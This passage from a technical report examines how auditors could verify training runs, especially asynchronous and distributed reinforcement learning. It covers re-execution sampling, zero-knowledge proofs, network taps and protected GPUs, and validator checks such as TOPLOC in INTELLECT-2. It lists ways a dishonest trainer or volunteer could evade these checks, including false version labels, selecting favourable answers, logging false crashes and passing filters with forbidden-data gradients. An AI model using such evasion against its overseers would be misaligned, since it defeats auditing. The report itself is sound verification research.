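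They did not test asynchronous runs, but the overfitting test may work better than re-execution when the schedule is unknown. It checks only whether the model saw a document between two checkpoints, not which version of the weights a machine read. If a segment has 1,000 updates and at most eight are in transit when the trainer saves a checkpoint, only those eight can end up in the wrong segment.

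It is harder for the trainer to commit to the order of documents if a server hands them to whichever machine is free, though the trainer could use the seed to give each learner its own list. Merging might dilute the effect, since each document influences one learner directly and the global weights only through an average. An auditor might need the learners' own checkpoints as well as the global ones. These are inferences, and experiments would be needed to measure how much of the effect remains.

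### Choosing the sample in an asynchronous run

An asynchronous run has no single list of steps for the auditor to sample. In the earlier DiLoCo-type example, eight learners produced 800 intervals of 1,000 steps each, and the syncer performed 100,000 merges. No published method describes how to sample such a run, but the same arithmetic applies to the intervals and to the merges.

If one learner trained on undeclared data throughout, an eighth of the learner intervals are false, and an auditor who checks 24 intervals at random has a 96% chance of finding a false one. If only one interval is false, the auditor has to check 760 of the 800 for a 95% chance of finding it. These checks assume the merged fragments are correct, so the auditor has to check merges separately.

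Merging takes little computation, so the auditor may be able to check every merge and sample only the learners' work. The auditor would need all the fragments that the learners sent, which took up 333 terabytes in the earlier example. Checking every merge would also help to expose a learner that the trainer left out of the records. That learner can't appear in the sample, but if its fragments influenced the model, merges recomputed without them will not match the recorded ones.

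## Zero-knowledge proofs and hardware witnesses

An auditor who re-executes part of a run has to see the data and weights for that part, and many trainers will refuse to share them. A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it.

Such a proof covers only a computation, so it can't show that learner 5's fragment really reached the syncer too late for a merge. To verify events like that, the auditor needs a hardware witness, a device or protected processor that keeps its own record of the traffic or computation.

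### What a proof of training shows and hides

Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, define verifiable training as certifying that the new weights came from running the declared procedure on the committed data with the agreed settings. The public part of such a statement could be as short as four values:

- the Merkle root of the dataset
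- a hash of the training rules
- the root of the starting weights
- the root of the final weights

The trainer keeps the documents, weights, gradients and optimiser values hidden, but proves that it knows values that match the four commitments and obey the rules at every step. An auditor who has the delivered file can compute its root and compare it with the fourth commitment.

A valid proof therefore establishes that the trainer knows an admissible history, but not that this history happened or that the dataset is what the trainer says it is. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about data that a program fetches from the web. A trusted system can confirm which site the data came from, but not whether the site's information is correct.

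For an asynchronous run, the trainer could add the schedule to the hidden values, which would keep the speed of its machines and links private. The trainer would still have to commit to the schedule during the run. This use of the proofs is an inference, since no published proof system covers asynchronous updates.

### Systems that exist

To prove that it ran a computation correctly, the trainer writes the computation as a set of equations and commits to the intermediate values. Many systems then use the sumcheck protocol, which suits neural networks because every entry in a matrix product is a long sum. Xia and colleagues explain that the protocol checks a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds. A sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. In each round, the auditor sends a random number and the trainer answers with a small polynomial. The auditor does little work, but the trainer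 still has to process every term.

*zkDL* (2023) was an early system for proving whole training updates. It can combine proofs for several updates without following the order in which they ran. Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) proves full training iterations of an image classifier. VeriLoRA (2026) handles language models with billions of parameters, but covers only LoRA, a kind of partial fine-tuning. Akgül and colleagues also work with LoRA and fold the proofs for separate steps into one certificate for the run.

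In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then picks test texts, and the trainer proves what score the model gets on them. Because the trainer commits before seeing the texts, it can't tune the model to them. The proof works whether or not training was synchronous, but a stolen model would also pass because the proof covers only the model's performance, not its history.

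| System | What the trainer proves | Model size | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | A full training update | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second per update |
| Kaizen | A full training iteration | VGG-11, about 10 million | About 15 minutes per iteration |
| VeriLoRA | A LoRA step | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds per step |
| Akgül and colleagues | LoRA steps, combined | Not reported | 17–31 seconds per step |
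| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score | 1.1–13 billion | 41–131 seconds per test |

The times come from different hardware and security settings, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The last row also covers only the operations the prototype measured, on a 512-token text.

VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long to prove a training step as to run it. At 249 seconds per proof, proving 100,000 steps would take one GPU 288 days, although many GPUs could share the work. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step for a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the system handles one layer at a time.

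Full pre-training of a language model is much harder to prove, since every weight changes at every step. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual approach requires work proportional to the number of iterations. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical with current techniques to prove every backward pass of a large language model this way, so they chose to prove a score.

### Why finite-field arithmetic differs from GPU arithmetic

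Most proof systems calculate in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 equals 2, because dividing 9 by 7 leaves 2. Real systems use primes that are 31 to about 256 bits long. Arithmetic in the field is exact, so additions give the same result in any order, unlike on a GPU, where rounding along the way makes the result depend on the order.

Earlier systems convert the model to fixed-point numbers, for example by storing 0.1234 as the integer 1,234 in units of one ten-thousandth. The proof then covers the fixed-point calculation, not the floating-point one the GPU performed. Peigné and colleagues accept this for proofs about a model's answers but not for training, where the claim concerns a specific sequence of GPU operations. If a trainer used floating point but proved a fixed-point version of the training, the two would generally end with different weights.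 Akgül and colleagues avoid this mismatch by making the fixed-point approximations part of the declared procedure. This raises perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2–3%.

Rounding also prevents auditors from using a shortcut called Freivalds' algorithm. To check a trainer's claim that C is the product of two matrices, A and B, the auditor picks a random vector r and tests whether A(Br) = Cr, which takes far less computation than multiplying the matrices again. A correct C always passes when the arithmetic is exact, but in floating point the two sides add their terms in different orders and round differently, so the check rejects honest results.

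Researchers are working on proofs that tolerate small errors. Peigné and colleagues cite Bitan and colleagues' sumcheck protocol for approximate computations, and *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) belongs to the same line of work. A version suited to GPU arithmetic could reduce the largest part of the proving computation by a factor of 10 to 100, but researchers would first have to find an error limit that separates rounding from cheating.

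### A design for frontier pre-training

Peigné and colleagues propose proving that the floating-point calculation itself was done correctly. Their system splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and uses equations, called "constraints", to check that the GPU followed the standard rounding rules. Checking one multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints.

Checking everything this way is hopeless. One large matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, would need about 5 × 10¹³ constraints. At the speed the researchers assume for 1,024 GPUs, that is 14 hours of proving for a single operation. They therefore check random samples. The procedure runs as follows:

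1. Before training, the trainer publishes one hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a specification of the training step. The specification lists the layers, the number formats, the order of additions, the optimiser, the data order and the communication between chips. It stays private.
2. The auditor picks random documents from the committed dataset. The trainer runs a full training step on them and proves that it followed the specification. The resulting weights begin a public hash chain.
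3. At every later step, the trainer computes Merkle roots of six arrays in each layer, including the layer's input and output, and adds them to the chain.
4. Devices on the network hash the traffic between servers, so the trainer isn't the only source of evidence.
5. The auditor commits to a random seed before training, and reveals it only after signing the end of the chain. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries to check.
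6. For each check, the trainer loads the stored weights and reruns the calculation on GPUs. It passes the values to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program and proves that it ran correctly. The program compares the values with the published roots and the network hashes, then checks the sampled entries.

The second step also makes it harder to rehearse a run. If training continues from the weights this step produces, every later state depends on documents the auditor picked at random, so a trainer who had secretly finished the same run a month earlier would have different weights. This is an inference from the protocol, and the safeguard doesn't prevent a trainer from running ahead after the first step.

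With 4,605 sampled entries, the auditor has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰ of missing a change to 1% of an array, but would catch a change to one entry in every 100,000 only 4.5% of the time. Sampling steps has the same weakness, and the researchers describe the result as "detection-grade".

### Limits as running checks

The trainer can also commit in advance to limits, such as a maximum amount of computation. Each step proof then carries a running total:

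F(t) = F(t−1) + f(t), with F(t) ≤ F_max,

where f(t) is the number of operations that the specification assigns to step t. This adds one addition and one comparison, so it costs almost nothing. A proof for a step that exceeded the limit would fail. The trainer could make similar commitments about the number of steps, the absence of reinforcement learning, or the share of documents that a public classifier flags.

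A trainer can still try to leave computation out of the total, but Peigné and colleagues argue that large violations are easy to expose. A model with wider layers than declared has a differently shaped Merkle tree, so opening one weight in the first proof reveals the extra width. If the trainer used twice the declared data, half of the steps contain documents outside the committed dataset, and seven random checks have a 99% chance of finding such a step. Extra steps produce detectable extra network traffic. They estimate that an audit of computation alone would cost $15,000–25,000, far less than a general audit with hundreds of full-step proofs.

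### Estimates for an unbuilt system

Nobody has built the whole system. Peigné and colleagues estimate that it would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1, mainly because the computation has to be deterministic. Hashing accounts for 0.5–1.5 percentage points of that estimate. This assumes better software than the version they describe, in which hashing adds 1.6–3.3%.

Proving is an additional cost, and the trainer's machines could do it separately. On 1,024 GPUs, a proof covering every layer of one step would take about 7 hours and cost $14,000, while a check of one operation would take 20 seconds and cost $12. The researchers suggest combining 10,000 single-operation checks, ten full-step proofs and some proofs of intermediate size, for about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. These figures depend on an assumed proving speed and on the estimate of 90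 constraints, which could be from 50 to 150.

Their 36-month forecast for a proof of concept, which runs to mid-2029, depends on progress on several open problems at once. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the backward pass that computes the gradients, which nobody has done for a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. The researchers' first target is a model with only a million parameters, and they say a fundamental obstacle at that scale would force them to redesign the protocol.

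Another problem is that chips occasionally return a wrong number without warning, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a run of this size. A single error looks the same as tampering, and a dishonest trainer could disguise a violation as a series of errors.

The design also leaves out mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres. Training across data centres is open problem 12 on the researchers' list. It includes three difficulties that asynchronous training runs into: combining hashes from several sites, coping with clocks that are out of sync, and handling sites that report false information.

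### Where the design assumes synchronous training

The first assumption is that training follows a single chain of weights, where each step starts from the weights the previous step produced and computes its gradient from those same weights. An honest stale update breaks this rule. In the earlier one-weight example, the rule requires 0.81 after the second update, so a trainer who honestly got 0.80 couldn't produce a valid proof.

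The design also assumes that the inputs to a step determine its network traffic, so the trainer can rerun the step, reconstruct the traffic and match it to the hash recorded on the network. In an asynchronous run, messages from different updates share a link in an order that depends on delays, so rerunning one update can't reproduce the recorded traffic.

Third, the auditor needs an observer on every link between servers. This is difficult even in one building, and harder when several companies or countries share a run, because each may control part of the network and refuse to allow the others' devices on it.

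Two smaller assumptions also matter. The first is that the declared seed determines every batch, which fails if a server assigns documents to whichever machine is free. The second is that every step sends messages between servers, because otherwise counting messages can miss extra steps. For example, a DiLoCo learner that fits inside one server could take extra local steps without changing the traffic between servers.

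### Proving a stale update

None of the published protocols states a proof relation for stale updates. The one below is an original extension of the synchronous design. Let R_t be the root of the weights W_t and optimiser values m_t after t updates, and let G_t be the root of the gradient g_t. Machines may read weights up to s versions old, and r(t) is the version read for update t. The trainer would have to prove that it knows values for which all of the following hold:

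1. W_t and m_t match the current root, R_t.
2. W_{r(t)} matches the older root, R_{r(t)}, and t − s ≤ r(t) ≤ t.
3. B_t is the batch that the trainer recorded for update t, and its documents belong to the committed dataset.
4. g_t = ∇L(W_{r(t)}; B_t), and g_t matches G_t.
5. (W_{t+1}, m_{t+1}) = Opt(W_t, m_t, g_t), and the results match R_{t+1}.

Here Opt is the declared optimiser. The new root depends on the current root and on a gradient bound to an older root. If r(t) = t, this is the ordinary synchronous relation. In the one-weight example, the second update has t = 1 and r(1) = 0. The gradient is therefore 1.0 and the new weight is 0.90 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.80, and the honest trainer can prove this update.

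The trainer must publish r(t) in the hash chain before the auditor reveals the seed. Otherwise, the trainer could learn which update will be audited and then try several versions. The auditor must also take R_{r(t)} directly from the chain, or the trainer could compute the gradient from a different model and present that model as an old version.

The extra proving work is small. Matching a value to a root takes about 1,500 constraints, while checking one entry of a large matrix product takes about 1.5 million. The gradient calculation is the same size whichever version it uses.

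Other asynchronous designs need further changes. A pipeline whose stages have different delays needs a read version for each stage. If it doesn't keep old weights for the backward pass, it needs separate read versions for the forward and backward passes. In Hogwild!-type training, the trainer would have to commit to each mixture of weights that a processor read.

In DiLoCo-type training, a learner's own steps fit the original relation, because the learner computes each gradient from its current weights. But each learner needs its own chain, and two more relations have to connect the chains:

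- For a merge, the new global fragment must follow from the previous one, the outer momentum, and the recorded learners' fragments and token and step counts.
- For a load, the learner's new weights must equal its old ones except for the fragment it received. If the Merkle tree has a separate branch for each of the 24 fragments, the trainer only has to show that one branch changed.

The network hashes could work if the devices hashed each message separately and recorded its sender, receiver and order. An update's inputs still determine the contents of its messages but not their timing, so the trainer could reproduce the contents and take the order from the devices' records.

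Eight learners training at once could each be within the limit when they last reported, yet together push the running total past it before the next merge. The trainer could give each learner its own allowance or stop them all slightly early. The total must also include work that never reached the model, which a chain of global weights does not record.

### How much older state the trainer must keep

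In Peigné and colleagues' design, the trainer stores the weights from the last 100 steps so that it can answer challenges. For a model with 405 billion parameters at two bytes each, one version of the weights takes 810 gigabytes, and 100 versions take 81 terabytes.

In an asynchronous run, the window would also have to cover the largest permitted staleness. Keeping 100 updates open to challenge would take 108 versions, or about 87 terabytes, if staleness can reach 8, and 200 versions, or 162 terabytes, if it can reach 100. Eight DiLoCo learners, each with a window of 100 local steps, would need 648 terabytes. These numbers are this report's own extension of the published figure.

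All of these figures cover only the weights. Checking an Adam update also requires the two running values that Adam keeps for each weight. At four bytes each, those values would add 324 terabytes for 100 updates, although older versions of the weights that machines only read don't need them.

A window of 100 steps also lasts less than two minutes at the researchers' typical step time of about one second. They therefore describe a variant in which the auditor samples from each window and the trainer must respond before deleting the data. Alternatively, the trainer can keep occasional checkpoints and replay the steps in between, following the schedule log if the run was asynchronous.

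### Taps, network cards and protected GPUs

A proof about the schedule is only as good as the evidence for the schedule, which a trainer may have invented. Three kinds of hardware could provide independent evidence:

| Witness | What it records | What it misses | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive network tap | Traffic between servers | Computation, and traffic inside a server | Whoever installs and guards the tap and its key |
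| Attested network card | Traffic between servers | Computation, and traffic inside a server | The card's maker, firmware and supply chain |
| Protected execution on a GPU | The program it runs and the inputs it receives | Where inputs came from, and why they were late | The chip's maker and the security of the platform |

A passive tap copies the traffic on a cable without affecting it. The auditor can own the device, which makes it the strongest option against a trainer who controls all the software. But the tap copies gradients and other secrets, so the trainer has to trust it too. Peigné and colleagues compute the hashes with a secret key so that the auditor can't use them to check guesses about the traffic. In their basic version, the trainer and the tap hold the key. They don't address a tap that is compromised or colludes with the trainer.

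The hardware isn't ready either. Commercial taps exist, but nobody has built an open, formally verified one that can hash 400 gigabits per second. The auditor also has to work out which tensor each packet belongs to, which is difficult because NVIDIA's communication software may send partial sums in a layout that varies with its settings and has no stable public description.

An attested network card does the hashing inside the trainer's server. It signs its reports, and a secure start-up process lets the auditor check which firmware it runs. Existing clusters could adopt such cards sooner than taps, but an attacker who can alter the firmware or the supply chain could defeat them. Speed is also a problem, since NVIDIA's BlueField-3 hashes about 10 gigabytes per second and a full 400-gigabit link carries 50.

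Protected execution, also called a trusted execution environment, isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs a statement of which program ran. Peng and colleagues rate its overhead as low compared with cryptographic proofs. In an asynchronous run, the protected program could hash the weights, the batch and the gradient together and sign the result. This would record which version of the weights a machine used for its gradient, which the network devices can't do. This is an inference, and current GPUs may not support it at scale. According to Peigné and colleagues, NVIDIA's protected mode lacks both the interface and the speed to hash the traffic between GPUs in a server.

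### The order of events at different sites

Suppose a fragment takes 60 milliseconds to travel from site A to site B, and A's clock is 300 milliseconds ahead of B's. A tap at A records the departure at 500 milliseconds past noon, and a tap at B records the arrival at 260 milliseconds past noon, so the timestamps put the arrival before the departure. The auditor can still conclude that the sending came first, because matching hashes show that both taps recorded the same message. From many such pairs, the auditor can build the happened-before relation and check whether a snapshot is consistent.

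Attested cards could do the same and also sign a counter with every message, which would provide vector clocks signed with keys the trainer doesn't hold. Protected GPUs could sign counters too, and theirs could also cover the steps between messages. None of these witnesses can determine the order of two events that no chain of messages connects, but a replay doesn't need that order.

A dispute about lateness does depend on time, but messages in both directions can bound the difference between the devices' clocks. A reply from B to A that also takes 60 milliseconds appears to take 360, because A's clock is ahead. Since no message can arrive before it leaves, the first message shows that A's clock is at least 240 milliseconds ahead, and the reply shows that it is at most 360 ahead. That leaves an uncertainty of 120 milliseconds, the length of the round trip, which is precise enough to judge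 whether a fragment missed a grace window of several seconds if the trainer can't tamper with the clocks.

The auditor could then test a log entry that attributes a delay to a slow link. If the taps show that learner 5's fragment crossed the network in 60 milliseconds, the entry is false. If the fragment left the learner's server late, the taps can't show whether the learner was slow or the trainer's software held the fragment back. Protected execution doesn't settle this by itself, because the trainer's software still controls when messages enter and leave the protected program. That the witnesses could be used to check a schedule in these ways is an inference. Peigné and colleagues leave open the problem of clocks at different sites.

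## Stale model outputs and untrusted machines

Unlike the training data discussed so far, which exists before the run begins, much of the data in reinforcement learning is written by the model during training. The model receives a task, such as a math problem, and generates several answers. A program scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, some machines generate answers while others update the weights. By the time an answer is finished, the weights that generated it may be several versions old. The training machines typically compute the gradient at the current weights, so only the answers are stale. To trace each answer, an auditor needs its task and a label identifying the version of the weights that generated it.

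The version can also affect the update directly. Many systems use a method called GRPO, which compares each answer's score with the average for the same task. For every token it computes a ratio,

r = p_current / p_old,

where p_current is the probability that the current weights give the token and p_old is the probability under the weights that generated it. If the answer scored above average and r exceeds a limit, often 1.2, the token no longer contributes to the gradient. Suppose p_current is 0.30. If version 7 generated the token with a probability of 0.20, r is 1.5 and the token contributes nothing. If version 8 generated it with a probability of 0.28, r is 1.07 and the token counts. An auditor with the wrong version label would therefore compute a different update from the same text.

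### A delay of one second

Huang, Weng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Cleanba* how timing can change a run when nobody controls which version of the weights generates the data. They used IMPALA, an older method in which many processes play a video game and send records of their play to a learning process. The playing processes load new weights whenever they become available, even in the middle of a record.

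The researchers chose settings that would exaggerate the effect, with 80 playing processes, small batches, and records of 240 steps instead of the usual 20. On average, the weights changed 12 or 13 times during each record. The researchers then made the learning process pause for one second after each update, keeping every setting the same. With the pause, the weights changed about once per record, and the learning curves, compared across ten random seeds, were clearly different from those without it. They tested only one game, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other tasks. But an auditor can't assume that the declared settings determine the result, because a slower chip could have the same effect as the pause.

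Cleanba makes the learning process and the processes that generate its data wait for each other. From the third iteration on, the learning process always uses data from the second-latest version of the model. An auditor can therefore work out the correct version label from the iteration number, and any other label breaks the declared rule. A one-second pause slows the run but doesn't change which version generates the data, so nobody can blame a false label on an ordinary delay. On 57 Atari games, Cleanba reached a median score of about 165% of human level, the same as the IMPALA software it was compared with.

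### Several versions in use at once

Waiting wastes a lot of time with language models because their answers vary so much in length. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest 1% of answers were more than ten times as long as the median. The paper's system keeps several versions of the model in use so that short answers don't have to wait for long ones. The Chinese company Meituan has used it to train a model of about 500 billion parameters.

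A manager program attaches a version number to each task when it sends the task out. Only machines with that version work on the answer, though a half-finished answer can move between them. Training starts once enough answers are ready. Longer answers still in progress continue under their old version and join a later batch.

A setting, K, limits how many versions an answer may lag behind the weights being trained. In a case study, Hu and colleagues set K to 3. The window of permitted versions can't move forward until all the oldest version's answers have gone to training. In a test of 100 training steps, runs with K = 1 and K = 3 both closely tracked synchronous training, although the K = 3 run learned a little more slowly.

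The limit is measured in versions, not updates. In the published settings for the main experiments, the training machines made 16 updates before releasing each new version, so an answer three versions old was at least 48 updates old. An auditor comparing staleness limits between systems has to convert them to the same unit.

The case study covered 22,820 records, each with 16 answers. Answers from the current version were correct 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.6% for answers one version old. Hard problems contribute to this gap because they lead to longer answers, which are more likely to be stale when they arrive. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap was at most 0.62 percentage points. Late answers can therefore score below average even when the machine's operator is honest, so an auditor has to allow for difficulty before treating low scores as a sign that a machine secretly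 used a weaker model.

If each answer is labeled with one model version, an auditor can load that version and check whether it could have generated the text. Keeping the current weights and three older versions of a 500-billion-parameter model would take about 4 terabytes at two bytes per weight. But the trainer owns the manager program and could write any label. Hu and colleagues use the labels to control staleness and did not design them as evidence for an outsider.

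### Versions that change within an answer

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company Upstage, describes training a 250-billion-parameter model. When new weights are ready, the generating machines pause, load them and continue their unfinished answers. A long answer can therefore contain sections from several versions of the model.

The system records each token's probability and the model version that produced it when the token is generated. A token is "fresh" if its staleness is at most s_max. An answer is used in training only if its share of fresh tokens is at least ρ, and its stale tokens don't contribute to the gradient.

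Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens. Version 40 of the model generated the first 300, version 42 the next 500 and version 43 the last 200. The training machines have reached version 44, and s_max is 2. The first 300 tokens are stale because they are four versions old, while the other 700 are fresh. With ρ = 0.6, the system uses the answer but ignores the first 300 tokens when it computes the gradient. With ρ = 0.8, it drops the whole answer. Upstage describes this filter but doesn't give values for s_max or ρ, and an auditor would need both.

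The ignored tokens still influence training because the model read them before it wrote the rest. If version 40 came from an undeclared source, its text could affect the 700 tokens that do count. A provenance claim for this answer therefore has to cover all three versions. This is an inference from how the filter works.

After loading new weights, the machines recompute their stored intermediate values for the text so far. This helps an auditor because each new token then depends on the preceding text and a single version of the weights. If the machines had kept the old values, the auditor would need to know which earlier versions produced them.

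The log also has to record how the system selected answers. Upstage sorts the waiting answers by length, divides them into groups and takes the stalest answer from each, so the selection depends on which answers had arrived by then. It also excludes answers that failed because the software environment crashed. If more than half of the answers to a task remain valid, it duplicates some of them to fill the gaps. Otherwise, it drops them all. A dishonest trainer could log a false crash to remove an unwanted answer, much as it could log a false network failure to exclude a learner.

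### One version for each batch

*Periodic Asynchrony* (Lu and Luo, 2025) allows generation and training to overlap only within a batch. At the start of each iteration, all generating machines load the same weights. The training machines process answers as they arrive and add up the gradients, but update the weights only after processing the last answer. Every answer in the batch therefore has the same version label, and an answer from any other version is the result of a mistake or deliberate falsification, even if it arrives late.

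This can at most double the speed if generation and training would otherwise take turns. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the speedup was 1.92 times. But each iteration still has to wait for its longest answer, a delay that DORA avoids.

Lu and Luo also claim that the update is identical to that of synchronous training. Their proof assumes that changing the order of the terms doesn't change a sum. This is true in exact arithmetic, but they store gradients as 32-bit floating-point numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend on the order. A batch of 32 tasks with 32 answers each has 1,024 answers, which may arrive in a different order every time.

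Lu and Luo found similar accuracy and reward curves in their synchronous and asynchronous runs, but they didn't test whether the updates are identical. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the synchronous run trained on 827 million tokens and the asynchronous run on 918 million, so the two runs can't have used the same answers. To test this directly, one could save the answers from one iteration, add their gradients in two different orders and compare the resulting weights bit by bit.

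The equivalence holds for an auditor's purposes if the trainer logs the order in which it processed the answers. For 1,024 answers, the log takes about 1.3 kilobytes per iteration. Processing the answers in a fixed order would also work, but some would then have to wait for others. Either way, the auditor's chips have to reproduce the trainer's rounding.

Rounding differences can also grow faster in reinforcement learning than in ordinary training. If a tiny change in the weights leads the model to pick a different token, the rest of the answer may differ too, and later versions of the model will train on different text. An auditor can avoid this by checking the recorded answers against the claimed weights instead of regenerating them.

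### Answers from strangers' machines

The company Prime Intellect used a check of this kind in 2025, when it trained a 32-billion-parameter model with help from volunteers. Anyone with suitable hardware could generate answers. According to Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, generation took about 4.5 times as much computation as training, so more than four-fifths of the total came from machines that the company didn't control. The company kept the training machines and the validators, which check the answers, under its own trust. A step went as follows:

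1. The training machines published new weights and their hash. Distributing the 62-gigabyte file took 14 minutes on average.
2. A volunteer's machine downloaded the weights, compared the hash and asked which step needed answers.
3. A seed determined its tasks, so it couldn't choose easy ones. The seed combined the machine's address, the step number and the number of files it had already submitted for that step.
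4. The machine generated answers and recorded a short commitment to the model's internal values every 32 tokens.
5. A validator checked the file. The training machines used accepted files, while a rejected file cost the volunteer a penalty and removal from the run.

Because distributing the weights was slow, the answers came from versions at least two steps old. Each step contained eight updates, so even the first update in a step used answers from weights at least 16 updates old. In an earlier test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that training with delays of up to four steps matched synchronous training. The servers kept only the last five versions of the weights, and the system usually rejected or discarded answers from outdated versions.

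### How TOPLOC checks an answer

The commitments use a method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues developed in *TOPLOC* (2025) for checking companies that run models for customers. A model generates text one token at a time, but a validator who already has the text can process it all in one pass. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, checking can therefore be up to 100 times faster than generating.

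The generating machine takes the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer and encodes them as a polynomial, a formula that returns each value when given its position. The encoding takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens. The validator recomputes the values with the claimed weights and compares them. Ong and colleagues use the largest values because rounding affects small ones more.

A computer stores such a number in two main parts, an exponent for its rough size and a mantissa for its digits. For 16-bit models, the validator rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also rejects the answer if the exponents match but the digits are too far apart, measured by their mean and median difference. Ong and colleagues tested the method on models with 8 to 70 billion parameters:

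| What the generating machine used | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The claimed model, on various chips and software | At most 28 |
| The claimed model with an altered prompt | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

In these tests, the validator never rejected an honest answer or accepted a false one. But Ong and colleagues chose the limits after examining the honest results, so it isn't surprising that none exceeded them. The error rate may be above zero on other hardware or longer answers.

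### Telling one version from the next

The tests involved large changes, such as a different model or an added instruction. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that slight gradient updates are significantly harder to detect. Neighbouring versions in a reinforcement learning run differ by such an update. INTELLECT-2 used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, so versions one step apart were nearly identical.

A volunteer could exploit this by skipping a download and labeling output from the previous step's weights as output from the new ones. The validator would check the answer against the new weights and might well find the difference small enough to accept. TOPLOC can therefore distinguish a late honest answer from a different model's output, but may not distinguish it from an answer whose label names a slightly newer version than the one used.

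This probably does little harm to the model, since training tolerated delays of several steps, but it weakens a claim that a particular version produced a particular answer. If a volunteer and a validator both used reproducible operators, as in Verde, they could compare exact values and detect almost any change in the weights. That Verde's operators could be used this way is an inference, and they would slow down generation on the volunteers' machines.

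### What a genuine computation can hide

A dishonest operator can pass TOPLOC's check by generating the answer with a smaller model, then running the claimed model over the finished text once to get the right internal values. INTELLECT-2 therefore also checked the probability that the claimed model assigned to each token, since text from a smaller model contains too many low-probability tokens. To stop operators from cutting answers short, the validators accepted an answer only if it had reached the maximum length or the claimed model gave the end marker a probability above 0.1.

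The scores had less protection. The volunteers' machines ran the tests on code the model wrote, and the paper lists only a check that reported scores lie within a permitted range. A machine that reported a correct answer as wrong, or a wrong one as correct, would pass that check. An auditor could catch such reports later by rerunning the tests on the saved answers.

A volunteer might also generate ten genuine answers to a task and submit only the one that suits them. The seed fixed the tasks, but the listed checks don't fix the random choices made while writing an answer, so they wouldn't prevent this selection. This attack is an inference from the published checks, and Jaghouar and colleagues don't report anyone trying it.

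Validators also checked only a random subset of the submitted data, which usually took less than a minute. If they checked one file in ten, a volunteer who submitted only false files would have nine accepted on average before being caught. Removing the volunteer wouldn't undo those files' effect on the weights, so an auditor needs to know which unchecked files the run used.

### Filtering updates by their effect

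Validators can check answers quickly because the volunteers produce text. If volunteers compute gradients, a validator has to repeat most of the work to check one. Pluralis faces this problem with its asynchronous version of SWARM, and its published tests did not cover dishonest participants.

Byzantine-robust aggregation is a defence that takes less computation. The server checks the values in each update and rejects or shrinks updates that could damage the model. Damaskinos and colleagues proposed an asynchronous version called Kardam in 2018. The server divides the change in a machine's gradient since its last contribution by the change in the model over the same period. If this ratio is unusually high compared with other machines' ratios, the server drops the gradient. It also gives stale gradients less weight and limits how many consecutive updates can come from a small group of machines.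 The method assumes that fewer than a third of the machines are dishonest.

Zeno++, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta published in 2020, can cope with a dishonest majority, but the server needs a small dataset that it trusts. The server computes a gradient v on this data and accepts a machine's gradient g if

γ (v · g) − ρ |g|² ≥ −γε,

where γ is the learning rate, ρ penalises large gradients (it is unrelated to Upstage's threshold) and ε sets how lenient the test is. The product v · g is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction.

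The earlier one-weight model shows how this test can mislead an auditor. With a learning rate of 1.5, the first update takes the weight from 1.0 to −0.5. A late honest machine then sends the gradient 1.0, which it computed from the old weight. On trusted data with the same loss, v is −0.5, so its product with the gradient is negative and a strict server rejects the honest gradient. With a small ρ, the server would accept a gradient of −0.5 from a dishonest machine that did no training and guessed the value.

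The server is right to reject the late gradient, because applying it would push the weight further from the minimum. But the server's test checks only whether a gradient is useful for training. A gradient computed on a forbidden book may also reduce the error on the trusted data, and it would then pass the test. An auditor can learn from a log of accepted gradients what the server added to the weights, but not which data or version of the weights any machine used. Kardam has the same limitation, because it also examines only the numbers that machines send.

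### Repeating the checks after the run

INTELLECT-2's validators worked for the trainer, so an outside auditor can't treat their approval as independent evidence. A dishonest trainer could have approved files that failed the checks, or invented volunteers. The auditor has to repeat the checks on a random sample of files, which requires the answers, the commitments, the information behind each seed, and the weights that generated the answers.

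The weights would take up most of the storage. Each step used 4,096 answers, and if these averaged 5,000 tokens, their commitments would take about 165 megabytes. One version of the weights takes 62 gigabytes, so the versions from 100 steps would take 6.2 terabytes. The trainer should also publish hashes of the versions and answers during the run, so that it can't invent new ones afterwards.

If the sampled files pass, the auditor has good evidence that most answers came from the declared model or one very close to it. The auditor must then check that training on those answers produced the final weights. This is easier for INTELLECT-2 than for DORA or Solar Open 2, because its training machines recomputed the token probabilities with the weights from the start of each step. Once the answers are fixed, the updates don't depend on the older weights that generated them. The updates form a single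 sequence, so the auditor can re-execute a sample of them as in a synchronous run.
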